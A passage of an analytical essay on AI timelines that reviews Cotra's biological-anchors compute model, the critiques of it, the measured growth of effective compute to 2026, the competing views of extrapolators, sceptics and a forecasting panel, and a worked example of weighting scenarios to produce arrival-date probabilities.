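| Lifetime | A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
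| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

She also assigned less probability to low requirements. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 operations and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27.

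To turn compute into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Epoch AI gives her central assumptions as follows:

- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output.

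If better algorithms also halve the compute required every 2.5 years, *effective compute* (the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from those algorithms) grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025 under these assumptions. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052.

The model assumes that known kinds of training would work at some scale. Cotra thought there was about a 90 percent chance that the methods of 2020 would succeed with no more compute than evolution had used. She considered 75 percent defensible but could not see how someone would defend 50 percent or less. One of her arguments was that existing programs had learned some animal skills with far less computation than evolution used. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems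 performed in one second.

This argument makes it plausible that some very large amount of compute would be enough. It gives weaker support for a date, because 10^41 operations is 18 orders of magnitude more than the largest training runs of 2020 used, and a method that needs that much compute is hardly scalable in practice. A forecast for this century depends more on the weight given to the anchors that require less compute, which Cotra acknowledged was largely a matter of intuition. Her calculation counted the "none of these" case as no transformative AI before 2100.

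### The dispute over an unknown method

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that forecasters cannot derive a date from compute unless they know how a program will turn it into intelligence, and that they cannot learn this from the human brain. Evolution and human engineers work differently, so the amount of a resource that one needs is a poor guide to how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts.

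He also expected a change of method that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. This implies that general AI had no known method in 2021, by the definitions used for other problems. He still expected researchers to find a better approach well before the old one became affordable in the 2050s.

Carl Shulman answered in the comments that forecasters should focus mostly on compute because it had changed most. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour on AI had grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. He concluded that forecasters should put a large share of the probability on the next decade or so, while investment was rising quickly, and a lower chance per year on later decades if the growth of compute slowed.

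Another commenter asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let alpha-beta pruning match AlphaGo, or let a 1960s chatbot match GPT-3. The reply was that each algorithm improves with compute only over a certain range, and that new algorithms extend the range. On this view, performance can follow a smooth curve for decades while researchers keep replacing the algorithms. The commenter accepted that this might describe the past but saw no reason why the same curve should continue across very different algorithms.

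Chess shows why the two sides can disagree about the same history. One comparison in the thread involved Fritz, which won the 1995 computer world championship. A team with modern software could have won that event with about a fiftieth of the compute, while a team running the old software on modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure, hardware looks far more important. But the old software could not reach the playing strength of 2015 on any practical machine, which makes software look more important.

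Shulman's evidence supports the claim that compute drives progress once researchers have methods that can use it. It doesn't establish how much compute a transformative model needs, which was Yudkowsky's main complaint. Cotra's defenders can reply that her model wasn't meant to describe the most likely route. Epoch AI calls the date when someone could train one huge model a "soft upper bound", because developers would take a cheaper route if they found one.

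### How the model's inputs have fared

Cotra's projections can now be compared with several years of data. In 2025 John Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model, an extension of Cotra's, against Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies the results to Cotra's model. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold.

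Spending and chip prices came out fairly close to the forecasts. Neither forecaster had allowed for longer training runs, which added somewhat to the growth. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which multiplied effective compute by about 3 a year instead of the forecast 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. Without this adjustment, she would have used about 1.7-fold a year, which was still far too low. Alexander argues that the measured rate was low because the fixed result was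 easy by later standards, and algorithms improve faster on tasks at the frontier.

GPT-3 used roughly 10^23 operations in 2020. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's typical requirement if it grew at a constant rate from that level.

| Anchor | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
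| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

Fast growth makes the choice of anchor less important. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000 in compute, which takes 12 years to cover at 2.5-fold growth a year but five at 10.7-fold. The last column is not a forecast, because spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Algorithmic progress might also slow, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of it depended on growing compute.

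On this measure, effective compute had reached about 10^29 by late 2026. This exceeded the typical requirement of the lifetime anchor, but there had been no economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That counts against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 percent. The short-horizon requirement was still several hundred times larger, so the more important anchors remain untested.

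Alexander thinks the short horizon is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds but have not become general AI. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed for one piece of feedback during training, with METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Models trained mostly to predict the next word can now complete tasks lasting hours, which is some evidence that short-horizon training transfers to longer work.

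With Epoch AI's rates, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 for general AI. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's framework was sound and that one wrong input spoiled the result. But there is no outcome yet, so he compares the new date with current opinion. He also helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which general AI arrives soon. The data confirm that effective compute can be measured and grew quickly, but not yet that any of the anchors is the right amount of compute.

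Two earlier critics had identified the forecast of algorithmic progress as the weak point in Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that this forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that figure.

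Alexander also defends the strange anchors at the extremes, since keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the answer. A critic replied that if a method produces some estimates that nobody believes, their cancelling out is no reason to trust the rest. This objection is fair but limited, because a forecaster can still use the medium horizon alone to learn how sensitive the date is to growth.

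People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's change of method has happened. Alexander says it had not by early 2026. In his view, the models that arrived in 2024 and reason at length before answering are a bend in the trend. Others consider them exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because forecasts based on training compute alone would not have predicted their gains. Both descriptions fit the facts. The gains did surprise forecasters who looked only at training compute, but developers built reasoning models on top of existing language models, and the older scaling laws continued to hold.

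### Those who extrapolate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects present methods to get most of the way to general AI. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that 10^35 operations with the methods of 2020 would probably be enough for transformative AI. At the measured growth rate, effective compute would reach this level in about 2032. *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was roughly the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

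Their best argument is that the length of task that models can complete has kept doubling through several changes in technique. Alexander says the group guessed that a task length of a few weeks to a few months would be enough for AI to seriously speed up its own development. If METR's trend continues, the length will reach one working month between 2027 and 2029.

Once AI can do part of the work, it may speed up the rest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute required but added this feedback. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent of them. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that increase takes a little under four years, even without feedback.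 With the original inputs, adding the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it said that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. A company may set a target to motivate staff or attract investors, so a target is weaker evidence than a forecast. An automated researcher also falls short of general AI, though it could bring general AI closer.

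The extrapolators would be wrong if time horizons stopped growing while compute continued to grow. Their case would also be weaker if models could complete month-long test tasks but not do a researcher's job. The second outcome is harder to foresee, because real jobs include work that nobody has turned into a test.

### Those who say an idea is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. In his view, they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting. He thinks a machine needs an internal model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. His estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have ranged from several years to more than a decade, and he expects the timing to depend on new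 designs.

Sceptics also point to learning on the job. A new employee keeps improving for months, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can read notes about earlier work, but sceptics doubt that this can replace continual learning. If they are right, today's performance curves measure the wrong thing, because models could keep improving at tasks with a clear beginning and end without ever becoming able to hold a job.

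Some sceptics also said in early 2025 that models only matched problems to stored templates and had shown almost no progress in originality. One reply was that steady progress can go unnoticed for a long time. If successive models were four, three, two and one standard deviations below the average person at innovation, none would produce a useful new idea, but the next might. The proofs of open conjectures in 2026 support this reply, but they are weaker evidence about work without an exact goal, because mathematical statements are precise and proofs can be checked automatically.

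The strongest evidence against this position would be a system that used present methods with more compute and learned an unfamiliar job over several months. Success on more benchmarks would be weaker evidence, since LeCun and others already expect it. A sceptic's claim is hard to test unless the sceptic names a task that scaling alone cannot achieve.

### Those who expect the missing ideas soon

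Someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect general AI early. Sutskever said in a 2025 interview that the years from 2026 would be another age of research, and that a system able to learn as well as a person might take five to 20 years. Yudkowsky's 2021 argument is another example, as is Cotra's reservation that her own model gave too low a probability to AI by the later dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

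The best argument for this position is that the search is speeding up. Companies can run far more experiments than they could a few years ago, and AI systems now do much of the programming. Davidson's waiting-time estimate of the probability of general AI rose almost fourfold when he counted growth in compute as extra attempts.

However, more programming labour may not produce proportionally more ideas. If a third of the time in a research project goes into choosing what to try and waiting for large experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 2.5 times as fast. People who have worked in AI companies disagree about how large this slow part is. Some think fast engineering matters as much as good judgement, while others think the choice of ideas and the supply of compute determine how fast research goes.

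A forecaster can watch the rate of algorithmic progress to see who is right. If AI does a growing share of the research but the compute needed for a given result still falls only threefold a year, the extra labour is not speeding up the discovery of ideas much. Clearly faster progress would support the optimists, although it might come from refining known methods rather than finding the missing idea.

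### A wider panel

Most of the people quoted above have a public position to defend, and several work for or study the companies involved. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a broader panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

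The panel defined general AI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. This demanding definition explains part of the gap between the panel's dates and the extrapolators'. The institute's earlier forecasters also expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad much later than it did. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but one error about a subject with checkable answers doesn't show by how much.

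### Combining the cases

A forecaster who doesn't know which case is true can give each one a weight and average the probabilities:

P(t) = w·S(t) + (1 − w)·I(t)

The overall chance of general AI by year t is wS(t) + (1 − w)I(t), where S(t) is the chance if present methods scale, I(t) is the chance if an idea is missing, and w is the weight on the scalable case. Cotra also combined her anchors by taking a weighted average.

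In an invented example, w is 60 percent and the forecast starts at the end of 2026. If present methods scale, the median wait is six years, with about a two-thirds chance that it falls between three and 12 years. This range allows for a requirement near the middle anchors and somewhat slower growth in compute. If an idea is missing, the chance of success within m years is m/(120 + m), the formula Davidson used. The 120 is the 70 years without success since 1956 plus 50 years to represent initial pessimism.

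The table also includes a case in which the hazard rate for finding the missing idea starts at the same level, about 1 in 120 a year, but doubles every five years as research effort grows.

| By the end of | Methods scale | Idea missing, steady search | Idea missing, faster search | 60/40 mixture, steady | 60/40 mixture, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 28% | 3% | 4% | 18% | 19% |
| 2035 | 72% | 7% | 14% | 46% | 49% |
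| 2040 | 89% | 10% | 30% | 58% | 65% |
| 2050 | 98% | 17% | 80% | 65% | 91% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 38% | over 99% | 75% | over 99% |

With the steady search, the mixture has a median in 2037, but its middle half runs from 2031 to 2098. There is a 10 percent chance of success before the end of 2029 and a 10 percent chance that it takes until at least 2386. The faster search moves the median only about a year, to 2036, but moves the end of the middle half from 2098 to 2044. The early dates therefore depend mostly on the scalable case, while the late ones depend on how quickly people find ideas.

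A forecaster should average the probabilities from the two cases, not the median dates. The median is 2032 if general AI already has a scalable method, and 2146 if an idea is still missing and the search for it is steady. A weighted average of these dates would be 2078, but nothing makes that year especially likely, because by then the current method would almost certainly have either produced general AI or turned out not to scale to it.

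The median is also very sensitive to the weight w. With the steady search, it is 2034 if w is 80 percent, 2037 if w is 60 percent and 2052 if w is 40 percent. Once the scalable case has less than half the weight, the median depends partly on the long tail. Two people who agree about every trend in compute can therefore have medians nearly 20 years apart because they chose different weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, an even chance of arrival by 2050. Together these imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, which corresponds to a weight of only about 29 percent on the scalable case in the steady version of the example. The comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and the panel's definition is stricter.

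The 60 percent weight on the scalable case should fall if years pass without general AI. The probability of not having general AI by the end of 2035 is 28 percent in the scalable case and 93 percent in the missing-idea case. If it had not arrived by then, Bayes' rule, which multiplies each case's weight by the probability of the outcome in that case and rescales the weights to total 100 percent, would reduce the 60 percent to 31 percent. Another five years without general AI would reduce it to 16 percent.
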